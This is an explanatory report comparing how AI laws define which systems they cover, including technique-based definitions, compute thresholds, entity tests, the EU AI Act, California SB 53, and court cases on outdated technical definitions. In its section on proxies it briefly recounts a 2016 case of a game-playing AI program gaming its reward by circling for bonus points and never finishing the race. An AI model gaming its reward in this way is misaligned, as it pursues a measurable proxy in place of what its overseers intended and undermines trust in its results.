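# Which AI systems should the law cover? Functional and technical definitions compared

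## What does a law have to decide when it says which AI it covers?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the people who build, sell or use AI systems. A company may have to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, assess its risks, register it with a public agency, or report accidents. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) treats a register of the most advanced models as part of the basic legal machinery that governments should build. These duties have no effect until someone can say which models they apply to. For example, a developer that is working on four models and must test the "advanced" ones has to know which of the four count. The part of a law that settles this is its scope, and a covered system is an AI system or model to which the law's duties apply.

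A vague scope is expensive for both companies and the public. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that some companies comply with duties they never had, others break the law unintentionally, and the public gets less protection and more lawsuits over who the law covers.

Many government documents on AI don't define general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reviews 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from places that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Only 42 of them contain a definition. Of the 20 that are legally binding, 15 have none. Those 15 still have a scope, usually borrowed from an older body of law. For example, a 2026 resolution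 of Brazil's electoral court applies to whoever distributes synthetic campaign material, but not to the developer of the underlying model. A borrowed scope like this can work well for election fraud, but it does little for a government worried about the model itself.

### Models, systems and computing power

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. A system is the model plus whatever people need in order to use it, such as a chat window or a set of filters. The difference matters because duties on a model fall on its developer, while duties on a system can reach a hospital or bank that built something on top of the model. Of the 52 definitions Schwab and colleagues found in their documents, half described a model, only four clearly described a system, and many of the rest blurred the two. According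 to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), this blurring predictably leads to duties falling on the wrong party, on two parties at once, or on nobody.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and ten times as much as 10^25. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies.

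A model's abilities depend on more than its training compute. Inference, running a finished model to produce answers, also uses compute, and a model often answers hard questions better when it uses more. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can also improve its abilities, usually with far less compute than the original training took. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives the smaller model abilities that would have taken much more compute to train from scratch. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts at the request of the state's governor, lists the shift towards inference and the spread of distillation among the reasons training compute has become a less reliable measure.

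A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but laws define the term in their own ways, and some use a compute threshold. A model can therefore remain "frontier" under a statute long after more capable models have overtaken it.

### Defining AI is a different job from setting a scope

Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that lawmakers should not take the obvious approach of saying that a law applies to AI and then defining AI. His argument depends on distinguishing a law's scope ("this regulation applies to AI") from its definition of AI ("AI means the following"). If the scope relies on the term "AI", it is only as good as the definition of that term.

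Schuett drew six requirements for a legal definition from constitutional principles and good drafting practice in the EU and the United States. A definition should not cover things that need no regulation (over-inclusion) or miss things that do (under-inclusion). It should also be precise, understandable, easy to apply with the information people normally have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. He then tested existing definitions against these requirements, from Marvin Minsky's in 1969, based on tasks that would take intelligence if a person did them, to the one in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act.

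Definitions of AI did badly against Schuett's criteria. A definition built around achieving goals covers a program that plays board games, which does not need regulating. It arguably leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians, since that car fails at its goal. Many definitions also rely on the word "intelligence", whose meaning is itself disputed. Schuett rated the definitions debatable on ease of understanding and application, and gave them a clear pass only on flexibility, partly because some had already lasted for decades. He admits that the ratings are subjective, but a real case supports his complaint about over-inclusion. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, which relied on a definition of artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine mimic human behaviour. Commentators soon noticed that the law covered ordinary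 new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it.

Schuett responds to two objections. To the objection that courts deal with vague words all the time, he replies that some words are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguer ones, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. To the objection that the Commission's own proposal defined AI, he replies that the definition was an "empty shell", because two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses, determined what the proposal covered. But if a definition of AI is harmless when other criteria determine a law's scope, then his argument is only against relying on the term alone, and a law can still use it as a label.

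He recommends starting from the risk that the law is meant to reduce and defining its causes, which may be how the developer made the system, what people use it for, or what it can do. None of these definitions passes all six of his tests either, though all are more precise than "AI". Definitions based on a technique or a capability still cover harmless products, and a list of uses still misses some dangerous ones. So he would combine them, for example in a law covering facial recognition systems that are used for police work and built with supervised learning (training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer).

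### Five kinds of test

Schuett's list has three entries, and AI laws have since relied heavily on two more: how much computing power went into a model, and who made it.

A technical definition is based on how the developer built the system. It may name a technique, so that a law covers, for example, any hiring software that uses supervised learning. It may instead set a compute threshold and cover any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

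An entity-based test depends on the characteristics of the developer, not the model. A law might cover every AI company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, whatever it is training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want American law on the most advanced AI to cover large developers in this way. Such tests are common in other fields. American workplace-safety rules, for example, exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs.

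A functional definition covers systems according to what they do in the world, using either a capability test or a use test. Under a capability test, the law covers any model that can do a specified thing, such as giving an amateur real help in making a chemical weapon, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Under a use test, the law covers any system people use for a particular purpose, so a system becomes covered once a police force starts identifying faces with it. A functional definition can also take into account how many people use a system. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) favours tests of use and impact, with technical criteria used only sparingly.

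Most laws mix these tests. Adding a test with "or" widens the law, while adding one with "and" narrows it. California's vetoed 2024 AI safety bill switched from "or" to "and" within a few months. An early draft covered models that were above a compute threshold or had similar ability, while the final text covered only models that were above the threshold and cost more than $100 million to train.

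### Proxies and how they drift

Lawmakers usually care about harm rather than compute itself, but they use compute, measured in FLOP, because they can count it. Compute is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the law is really about. It stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's often-cited example of a sign that bans vehicles from a park. If the ban is meant to spare visitors from diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because it keeps out vehicles that burn no diesel. If it is meant to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because most loudspeakers are not attached to a vehicle. An imperfect proxy can still be worth using. The philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out that a 55-mile-an-hour limit is far easier to follow and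 enforce than an order to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50.

The article takes its title from a problem in AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go with winning. The program learned to score more by circling in one spot to collect bonuses, crashing into other boats, and never finished the race. "Governance misspecification" is the same mistake in law, where a rule is based on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose.

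People can exploit the gap between a law's wording and its purpose. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, and Soviet engineers developed a missile that came down before completing a full circle of the earth, so it was never technically "in orbit". Economists call the general danger Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

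A legal definition can stop serving its purpose even when nobody is trying to evade it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes American export controls on supercomputers, the closest thing AI law has to a precedent for compute thresholds. In 1991 the controls applied to any machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As commercial computers improved, the government repeatedly raised the threshold, which reached 85,000 million by the end of 2000, more than four hundred times the original figure. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked. The metric still stayed in force until 2006.

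### Rules and standards

A law must also choose between a rule, which fixes its content in advance, and a standard, which leaves the content for someone to judge case by case. The textbook examples are a speed limit, which is a rule, and an order to drive safely, which is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the two by what they cost and who pays. The government pays for a rule once, when it works out the right line before anybody acts. The cost of a standard recurs with every decision, and it falls on each company and its lawyers as they guess what a court would say, and then on the court. Kaplow adds that when people can cheaply find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to follow it.

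He also separates this choice from the choice between simple and detailed law, since either a rule or a standard can run to fifty pages.

On that reasoning, detailed rules save less work when a law covers a few very large developers with legal departments than when it covers thousands of small firms. Good rules are also hard to write while a government does not yet know where the danger lies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) applies this point to the most advanced AI and recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision, then moving towards rules as regulators learn more.

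That recommendation concerns what developers must do, but the same choice arises separately for which developers must do it. A law can have a precise scope and a loose duty, for instance by requiring "reasonable care" from anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. Scope can also fall between precise and loose. A rebuttable presumption treats a model as covered once it crosses a threshold, unless its developer proves otherwise. A catch-all is an open-ended category at the end of a list that covers products the list does not name. US securities law has relied on one since the Supreme Court set out a test for it in 1946.

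### Four questions for any test

The history of bad proxies suggests asking whether a developer can evade a test by changing a product so that it falls outside the definition but keeps the features the law was aimed at. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chip maker Nvidia modified its restricted designs to fit the new limits and kept selling there. The government took a year to close the gap.

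A definition also becomes obsolete as technology changes, covering the wrong things even when nobody is trying to avoid it. Stricter enforcement does not help with this, so the definition has to be revised. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that governments be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the threshold.

Another question is whether a developer can know in advance that the law covers it. Schuett notes that this is partly a constitutional matter in Europe and America. EU law must let people ascertain their obligations, and the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. It also helps if outsiders can check whether the law applies. Very few companies complied with an earlier AI rule in New York when each could decide for itself whether the rule applied.

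The last question is whether anyone can apply the test before developers have to comply with the law. Developers estimate training compute before they start training, if only to set a budget. They learn what a model can do mostly after training it, and how many people will use it only after releasing it. If the test depends on capabilities or number of users, a developer may learn too late that it had a duty to take care in choosing training data.

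## Does defining AI by its technique work?

The European Union made the clearest attempt to define AI by technique. In April 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft AI Act that defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one listed technique and could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by people. The list, Annex I, covered three groups of techniques: machine learning, in which software learns from data; "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which include older programs that draw conclusions from facts and rules supplied by human experts; and statistical approaches, along with search and optimisation methods.

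The third entry caused many of the definition's problems. Glauner (2022) pointed out in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* that the draft classified software that computes a mean as AI, because computing a mean is a statistical procedure. Glauner, a German AI professor who had given evidence on the draft to committees of the German and French parliaments, concluded that the definition covered almost all existing and future software. He also noted that the draft covered only "software", so it left out AI built purely in hardware.

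Glauner saw little need for AI-specific law, and his warning that every company using software would face unforeseeable risks went too far. The heavy duties in the draft depended on a separate list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. A program that averaged a shop's sales figures would have counted as AI but faced almost no obligations. The difficulty arose when a simple program was put to a listed use. An employer who ranked job applicants by their average test score in a spreadsheet would arguably have been running a high-risk AI system. Whether the law should cover that spreadsheet depends on the law's purpose. It should if the aim is to prevent unfair hiring, because a spreadsheet can do as much damage as a neural network, but not if the aim is to regulate software that nobody can explain.

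*Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing for the European Parliament, described the draft definition as "technology-neutral", but it was neutral only in that it excluded hardly any technology.

The Council, which represents the national governments, cut the statistical entry in late 2022, and the Parliament dropped the whole list the following year. The final Act, in force since August 2024, follows the wording of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and notes separately that such systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. Article 3(1) of the Act moves that note into the definition, so an AI system must operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It must also infer, "from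 the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as content or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment.

Defining AI by its technique is now the usual approach in law. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* collects 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and uses the EU's as its worked example because it is the most common. Weitzel criticizes the collection as a whole, finding that a quarter of the jurisdictions had definitions that would count a dollar-store calculator as AI and another third had no definition.

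### What counts as inferring

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February and formally adopted in July, divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. Any computer, including a quantum one, counts as a machine. Autonomy excludes only systems that work entirely under manual control, so a program that needs a person to enter the data still qualifies if it works out the answer by itself. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition says only that a system "may" have it. A system's objectives can be implicit. The definition therefore relies almost entirely on the word "infers" to separate AI from other software.

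To explain the word "infers", the Commission turns to recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible. These were the first two entries in the old Annex I, the list of techniques that was dropped from the definition. The recital leaves out the statistical approaches that were also on that list.

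Under the guidelines, a spam filter that learned from emails marked "spam" or "not spam" is AI. A robot arm that learned to grasp objects by trial and error also qualifies, as do the early expert systems that diagnosed patients using rules and facts from doctors. The definition excludes a database search for last month's customers, a dashboard of sales figures, and a forecast that tomorrow will be as warm as last week's average. It also excludes a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions with rules of thumb. Some systems that use machine learning are excluded too, such as one that speeds up a weather simulation or one that allocates bandwidth on a satellite.

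The principle behind this sorting is hard to find. Recital 12 excludes systems that run only on rules defined by people, but the guidelines cover the expert systems, whose rules came from doctors. The guidelines also list searching among the operations of logic-based AI, but they exclude the chess program, which does little besides search. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, argues that the examples lack any obvious underlying logic and magnify contradictions already in the recital.

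Some of the exclusions do not concern technique. The Commission accepts that a simple prediction system may technically use machine learning but excludes it "due to its performance", meaning that a basic statistical rule could do as well. That is close to a capability test. The definition began as a list of methods, became a description of what a system does, and then acquired a list of methods again. It now also has exceptions for systems with limited performance.

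### The case of simple regression

Regression is the hard case with the most money at stake. A bank that uses logistic regression gives a computer its records of past loans, and the computer works out how much weight to put on income, missed payments and other factors. The bank then uses the weighted sum to estimate the chance that a new applicant will default. The Commission itself describes this as supervised learning. Credit scoring is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so whether logistic regression counts as AI decides whether the bank faces some of the Act's heaviest duties or almost none.

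The guidelines exclude systems from the definition if they improve mathematical optimisation or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regression itself is excluded, or that only programs that speed up regression are. The passage's heading, which is about improving mathematical optimisation, supports the second reading, as do the examples that follow, none of which involves a decision about a person. The sentence after the quoted one supports the first reading, because it describes models that can infer but do no more than "basic data processing".

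Readers have disagreed about what the Commission's guidelines exclude. *What is an AI system?*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, states that the Commission explicitly excludes linear regression, while Data Protection Report says only that it "could" be excluded. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded logistic regression on request. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the guidelines as unclear in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, so a bank that wants certainty will have to wait for the court to decide a case.

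If the broad exclusion is right, a bank could leave the Act's scope by replacing a neural network with a regression, and still turn down much the same applicants. This is evasion by the definition used here, but not an especially alarming kind, because a regulator can read the weights in a regression and see what drove a refusal, which is far harder with a neural network. A law that nudges banks towards simpler models may therefore have an unintended benefit.

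The Commission treats the fact that people have used a system "for many years" as a sign of basic data processing. The sign is not decisive, but it has the odd effect of making a method less likely to count as AI as it becomes more familiar, whatever harm it does. On that reasoning, today's neural networks should start to qualify for exclusion in a decade or two.

### Why name a technique at all

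The case for technical wording is stronger than the history of Annex I suggests. An engineer can say whether a product will use supervised learning before building it, and an inspector can check the answer against the code and design documents. The 2021 draft would have required developers of high-risk systems to record their methods, training data and main design choices. Nobody has to predict what the product will be able to do or how customers will use it. The word "infers" does not give the same certainty, as the regression problem shows. Technical terms have this advantage only if their boundaries are clear, and even a clear term can be too broad. "Statistical approaches" was easy to check but useless because it covered nearly every product.

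Some risks also come from the technique itself. Ojanen (2025) makes this argument in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, against the principle that legislators should regulate the effects of technology without naming particular technologies. That principle has guided much EU law since the 1990s. It began in telecommunications, where it mattered little to the public which network carried a call. Ojanen thinks AI is different. Machine learning projects past social patterns into future decisions and can entrench the biases in them. Larger models can behave in ways that nobody programmed. A duty to explain a decision may need different content for different algorithms. A general model has no single intended purpose, so it is hard to classify under a law that considers only a product's purpose.

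Whether defining AI by its technique works depends on the harm the law targets. A hand-written rule that rejects job applicants from certain postcodes discriminates without using machine learning, so a law against unfair hiring would gain little by covering only machine learning, and it would miss that rule. A technical definition does suit a law aimed at unpredictable behaviour, because large trained models surprise their developers in a way that short lists of hand-written rules do not.

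The AI Act gives Ojanen's argument some support. The 2021 draft relied on lists of uses and had no category for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations, as chatbots with many uses spread. Ojanen concludes from nine policy documents that this departure from technology neutrality made the Act broader and more likely to last. The documents can show that the category filled a gap in the draft, but not that it will last, since the Act only came into force in 2024.

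Technique plays a smaller part in the definitions of foundation models and general-purpose AI models. Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and they mentioned self-supervision as the usual training method. A self-supervised system makes its own labels from raw data, for example by hiding the next word of a sentence and learning to predict it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also mentions self-supervision on large amounts of data, but after the words "including where", so general models trained in other ways are covered too. Whether a model qualifies depends on its "significant generality" and its competence at many different tasks.

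President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that "generally uses self-supervision", which allowed exceptions, but strictly required "at least tens of billions of parameters". A model with five billion parameters therefore fell outside the definition however dangerous it was, and distillation is a good way to make small models more capable. Descriptive wording like "generally uses" helps readers recognise the technology, whereas a strict technical requirement makes the law's scope depend on a technical fact and becomes outdated as the technology changes.

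### Facebook's text messages

American courts have already had to apply an ageing technical definition. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", which it defines as equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers by means of "a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. Congress was concerned that machines dialling at random were reaching emergency lines, and that machines dialling in sequence could tie up every line at a single business.

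Noah Duguid kept getting texts about logins to a Facebook account, though he had never had one, and he could not make them stop. He sued on behalf of everyone in his position. Facebook replied that its system texted numbers it already had on file and did not generate any. The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) came down to whether, grammatically, the law's words about a number generator applied to both "store" and "produce" or only to "produce". The Court decided without dissent that they applied to both, so Duguid lost.

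Duguid had argued that number generators were a "senescent technology", so Congress could not have meant to build a lasting law around them. The Court answered that this might be true, but that judges cannot rewrite a statute to update it. It also objected that if storing numbers and dialling them automatically were enough, virtually every modern mobile phone would be an autodialer. The case shows how a technical definition can become outdated. By 2021, one reading missed the mass texting that people were complaining about, the other covered nearly everyone's phone, and the wording supported no sensible reading in between.

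The case provides less evidence about evasion. Facebook was sending security alerts, and there was no need to assume it had designed them to get round the law. But the ruling showed others how to do so. VOA quoted Duguid's lawyer, Sergei Lemberg, as saying that anyone could now avoid liability by using technology like Facebook's. He had just lost the case, so some pessimism was to be expected, but he was right on the main point, because a marketer who dials from a bought list is outside this definition. Reuters (2021) reported calls for Congress to update the law.

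The 1991 definition still fits the harms that Congress described, which came from dialling at random or in sequence, so it would be too harsh to call it a failure on this evidence. The same statute still bans calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, as SCOTUSblog noted. That test depends on what the person answering the phone hears, and it has aged better. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which administers the statute, concluded that "artificial" voices include those cloned with AI.

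### Aereo's tiny antennas

Aereo sold subscriptions that let people watch broadcast television over the internet, without a licence from the copyright owners. It had thousands of antennas the size of a dime. When a subscriber chose a programme, Aereo assigned them their own antenna, saved a separate copy in their folder, and streamed that copy a few seconds behind the broadcast. Two people watching the same show used two antennas and two copies.

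There was no engineering need for this. American copyright law gives owners the right to perform their works "publicly", and the federal appeals court in New York had suggested in an earlier ruling that sending each viewer a personal copy was a private performance. The same court accepted Aereo's argument, though a dissenting judge called the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance".

The U.S. Supreme Court's *ABC v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014) reversed that decision by six votes to three. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that early cable companies did not "perform" the broadcasts they relayed, because they merely gave viewers a better antenna. Congress rewrote the law in 1976 to overturn both rulings, and the new wording covered sending a performance to the public "by means of any device or process". The Court reasoned that Aereo did what the cable companies had done. Justice Breyer, writing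 for the Court, asked why a subscriber would care whether a show came from one large antenna or a small personal one. If the difference counted, every cable company could avoid paying for broadcasts by installing small antennas.

Aereo's design did not save it, because the clause concerned the service that viewers received and the design changed only the equipment behind it. The wording had also remained usable through almost forty years of new technology. But this approach created uncertainty, which Justice Scalia described in his dissent. Under the older approach, he argued, a company was directly liable only if it chose the copyrighted material itself, and Aereo's customers made that choice. He called the majority's replacement a "looks-like-cable-TV" standard with no criteria. If the test was live television, Aereo could avoid liability by making customers wait until a show had finished.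 If the test was recording broadcasts at a customer's request, remote video recorders would also fail it, though the majority said it was not deciding their status. Scalia thought Aereo might still be liable, since the networks' other copyright claims had not been decided. He wrote that there would be a loophole only if those claims failed, and that Congress should be the one to close it. The majority left cloud storage for a later case.

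Scalia's complaint is fair, but the majority had more guidance than he acknowledged. Congress had already changed the law specifically to cover cable television, so the judges could compare Aereo with cable. A law on new AI models would often give judges no such comparison. Neither case involved the situation that most worries people who write AI laws, in which a company redesigns its product to escape a narrow technical definition. Facebook had not redesigned anything, and the clause Aereo tried to escape was broad.

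The next stage of the dispute is a slightly closer comparison. After losing because it resembled a cable company, Aereo claimed the copyright license that lets a "cable system" relay broadcasts without the owners' consent for a modest fixed fee. Haynes Boone's *Section 111 Compulsory License for Internet Streaming* (2016) recounts that a federal court in New York rejected the claim and that Aereo soon filed for bankruptcy. FilmOn, a competitor with the same kind of antennas, made the same claim in several courts and won once, in California.

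The Ninth Circuit's *Fox Television Stations v. Aereokiller* (2017) overturned that win. The statute describes a cable system as a facility that sends out programmes by "wires, cables, microwave, or other communications channels". FilmOn wanted a "technology agnostic" reading, in which the internet was one more channel. The judges found the text unclear on the point and deferred to the Copyright Office, which had long rejected that reading. They noted that courts may read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, so adding "or other" may not keep a technical list up to date. They also refused to read the definition as broadly as the clause under which Aereo had lost, which applies to any device or process "now known or later developed". They wrote that Congress could easily have offered the licence to every kind of relay service, but had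 instead created one for cable systems and separate ones for satellite carriers.

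## How do compute and company-size thresholds work?

Compute thresholds are also technical definitions, but they use a number, so nobody has to decide whether a piece of software "infers". A developer calculates compute by multiplying the number of chips it used, the number of operations each chip could perform per second, the average share of that top speed the chips reached (their utilisation), and the number of seconds they ran.

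Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 2 × 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so they average only 40% of that speed. Together they perform 20,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 1.6 × 10^19, operations per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about a week and the 10^26 threshold in American state laws on the 73rd day.

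People often confuse the total number of operations used to train a model with the number of operations chips perform per second. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan give the threshold in California's 2024 bill as 10^26 operations "per second", a speed far beyond that of any group of chips in existence.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the model's design. For many language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) approximate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training run. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens also comes to 1.2 × 10^26.

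The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Runs near the threshold can therefore be reported on the wrong side of it. For example, a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 for a run that took 1.1 × 10^25.

### What goes into the count

Calculating training compute is easier than agreeing on what to include in it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter, notes that the field has no standard way of measuring it. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning.

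In early July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan published a list of hard cases for compute thresholds. They asked whether a developer should count the compute that one model uses to write training data for another, and the compute used to repeat work after a run crashes. They also asked how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, or a new model whose more efficient design came from an older, covered one.

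Eleven days later the European Commission answered some of these questions. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. This includes compute used to generate training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. It also includes compute for data the developer discards, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute for safety testing and for training any larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one. A distilled model can therefore have a low total even if its "teacher" took a lot of compute.

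The Commission also excludes experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". It is unclear whether this exclusion applies when an AI system runs the experiments and learns the lessons, a situation close to the last case on Ball and Ramakrishnan's list.

American states count compute differently from the EU. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier models (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other "material modifications" by the developer, but does not mention machine-written data. The same model could therefore have different compute totals under EU and California law. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that totals could also differ between states that appear to share a threshold.

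The EU measures compute in floating-point operations, while the American laws use "integer or floating-point operations". Integer and floating-point arithmetic are two ways for a chip to handle numbers. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, advised the EU to say "operations" instead, because training relies mostly on floating-point arithmetic today but might not in the future.

### Where 10^26 came from

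The 10^26 figure entered American policy in October 2023 through President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to tell the government about their work on the most powerful models and asked the Secretary of Commerce to define which models those were. Until the Secretary did so, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

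When Heim wrote about the order in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26, though one seemed to have crossed the biological threshold. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 10^26 was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the order came out. The threshold therefore covered no existing general-purpose model and would apply only to the next generation. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above this figure especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and that most supporters of the same threshold in California's bill defended it only as a rough proxy.

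President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had settled its reporting rules, but states continued to use its interim threshold of 10^26 operations. California's vetoed 2024 bill had already included that threshold, and SB 53 later adopted it, followed by laws in New York and Illinois. These laws did not adopt the order's lower threshold for biology. SB 53 covers only foundation models "designed for generality of output", so it excludes a specialised model trained on genomes, whatever its size.

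European lawmakers chose a figure ten times lower. Their 10^25 took in models that already existed, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

### The thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Compute threshold | Company-size test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" | None | Applies since August 2025, enforced since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
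| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties for "large" frontier developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means the danger of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations belongs in this class, but its developer can contest this. Developers of models in this class must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

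The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins and, if it will pass 10^25 operations, to report the figure within two weeks. The company with 20,000 chips would have to report before starting the run. SB 53 also applies before a model reaches its threshold, because its definition of "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

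The federal government has no threshold in force. The Great American AI Act, which would regulate AI nationally, is still a draft. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases "based on unspecified criteria". Companies can do little to prepare for such criteria, whereas they can look up a compute threshold such as 10^26 operations, whatever its merits.

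A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is subject to the EU's strictest model rules but none of the U.S. state frontier laws. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, expects legal definitions of frontier models to diverge further. It wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on capabilities.

### The EU's lower threshold

The AI Act also places lighter duties on the much larger class of general-purpose models. Their developers must document how the model works, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A model falls in this class if it is general and competent at many tasks, and a small company could argue for months about whether its model meets that test.

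The European Commission decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible, so it used compute here as well. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The threshold comes from a remark in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters should count. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size and found that most had used between 10^23 and 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Parameter count alone would have been a poor guide, since one of the eight had 3.8 billion parameters and fell below the threshold, while another had only 600 million and exceeded it because it had trained on about eleven times as much text.

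This test is only indicative, so hard cases still depend on the Act's wording. A speech-to-text model may take 10^24 FLOP to train and produce language, but the Commission excludes it because it does only one job. The Commission excludes a model that turns lyrics into songs for the same reason. A model below 10^23 FLOP can also count if it is unusually versatile. Using the threshold as a rough guide seems sensible, since it saves most people from having to apply a functional test but doesn't replace that test.

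### When a modified model counts as a new one

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. Under the AI Act, this may create a new model with a new responsible party, but the Act does not set the point at which that happens. Under the European Commission's threshold, a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of its developer if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

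The Commission reasons that training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would cover trivial changes to large models and miss thorough changes to small ones. California's 2024 bill would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

For the 1.2 × 10^26 model, a third is 4 × 10^25, four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many techniques applied after training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, while using far less compute. A company could therefore transform a model while staying well below the one-third threshold.

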